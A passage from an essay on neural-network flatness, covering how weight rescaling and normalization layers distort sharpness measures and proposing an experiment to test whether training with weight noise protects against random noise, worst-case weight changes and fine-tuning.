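A network's weights can change a great deal without changing its output. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight, *w*₁, and then by another, *w*₂, returns the input unchanged when *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1, and also when *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error on an input of 1, its total curvature is *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second. The same noise on each weight therefore raises the loss about 50 times as much with the second pair. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a real network can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp.

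Changing each weight by 1% affects the two networks equally, so measuring noise relative to the size of the weights removes this problem. The conflict over long training involves noise of a fixed size. If weights grow during training, the same noise becomes a smaller fraction of them, and a basin can appear to widen even though the network's function tolerates noise no better than before. Growing weights would not explain the increase in sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found, because they would tend to hide it, but shrinking weights could exaggerate it.

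Rescaling could also mislead a test of noise training. Many networks contain normalization layers, which cancel any overall change in the scale of their inputs. Such a network can reduce the effect of noise of a fixed size by enlarging the weights before those layers. It would then seem more tolerant of random and directed changes of a given length, and noise training would look protective even if the network's function had not changed.

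Rescaling between layers doesn't affect some measures of flatness, but these measures can mislead in other ways. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses several measures, including two of this kind, to compare image networks trained with and without aids such as SAM and altered images. Networks trained with the aids often reached sharper minima, yet they classified new images better and coped better with corrupted ones. Among networks trained without aids, flatter minima went with a smaller drop in performance on new images. Flatness can therefore be linked to better performance within one group of networks but to worse performance when comparing groups.

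Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found two faults with a popular shortcut for measuring flatness in a network's last layer. The first is that adding the same numbers to the weights for every class can make the shortcut's value arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. The second is that a robustness guarantee other researchers derived from the shortcut assumes that the loss on each example has no slope once the average loss has reached its minimum.

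Opazo uses a dataset of three examples to show why this is wrong. All three have the same input, 1, but two belong to class A and one to class B. The best classifier gives A a probability of two thirds. The average loss then has zero slope because the slopes for the two A examples cancel the slope for the B example, but each example's own loss still has a nonzero slope. Changing an A example's input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times what the guarantee allows.

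The same applies to changes in the weights, so researchers need to measure the damage to each behaviour directly instead of relying on the curvature of the average loss.

### A decisive experiment

The experiment would train networks with the same design and data at several levels of weight noise, including none, and repeat each level with different random starting weights. Half of this work has already been done. Jacobson and colleagues trained networks at seven noise levels, scaled the noise to the size of the weights and measured random damage. Stutz and colleagues measured directed damage, but for bit flips rather than weight changes of a set length.

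The comparison should use networks that perform equally well before anyone alters them, for instance versions saved when each reached the same loss. Otherwise a noise-trained network might look less fragile only because it fits its data less closely, like a language model that stopped training early.

Researchers would then alter each network in three ways: with random noise, with the most damaging change they can find, and by fine-tuning. Each time, they would limit the change in every layer to the same fraction of that layer's length, after removing any numbers that all classes share in the last layer. They would repeat the tests with changes of many lengths, because protection may extend only to short directed changes. In every test they would record the loss and the scores on separate behaviours.

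Measuring fragility requires a strong search for the worst change. When Stutz and colleagues let an attacker flip 320 bits in an unclipped network, a search for any kind of mistake raised its error rate to only 9%, while a search that tried to make the network give the same answer to every image raised it to 91%. A weak search could make noise-trained networks in particular look more robust than they are, because their loss is flatter nearby and gives the search less slope to follow.

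Fine-tuning should include both harmless and harmful data. Researchers would also need to check how much each network had learned, because one that learns less from a weight change of a given length may forget less for that reason alone. The table shows the damage each hypothesis predicts at a given relative length as training noise increases.

| Hypothesis | Damage from random noise | Damage from the worst change | Damage from fine-tuning |
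|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Neutral | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Harmful | Falls | Rises | Rises if fine-tuning moves along the sharper directions |

The last two columns could also move in opposite directions. If damage from the worst change rose while damage from fine-tuning fell, noise training would help customers who fine-tune a model, but also attackers who want to break it. The parallel with HOT would then hold for attacks but not for ordinary use.

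Repeating the experiment with narrower and wider networks would test both whether noise training does harm and whether scarce capacity is the reason. If it is, the harm should be greatest in narrow networks and shrink as width increases. If the harm is just as large in wide networks, scarce capacity is probably not the cause.
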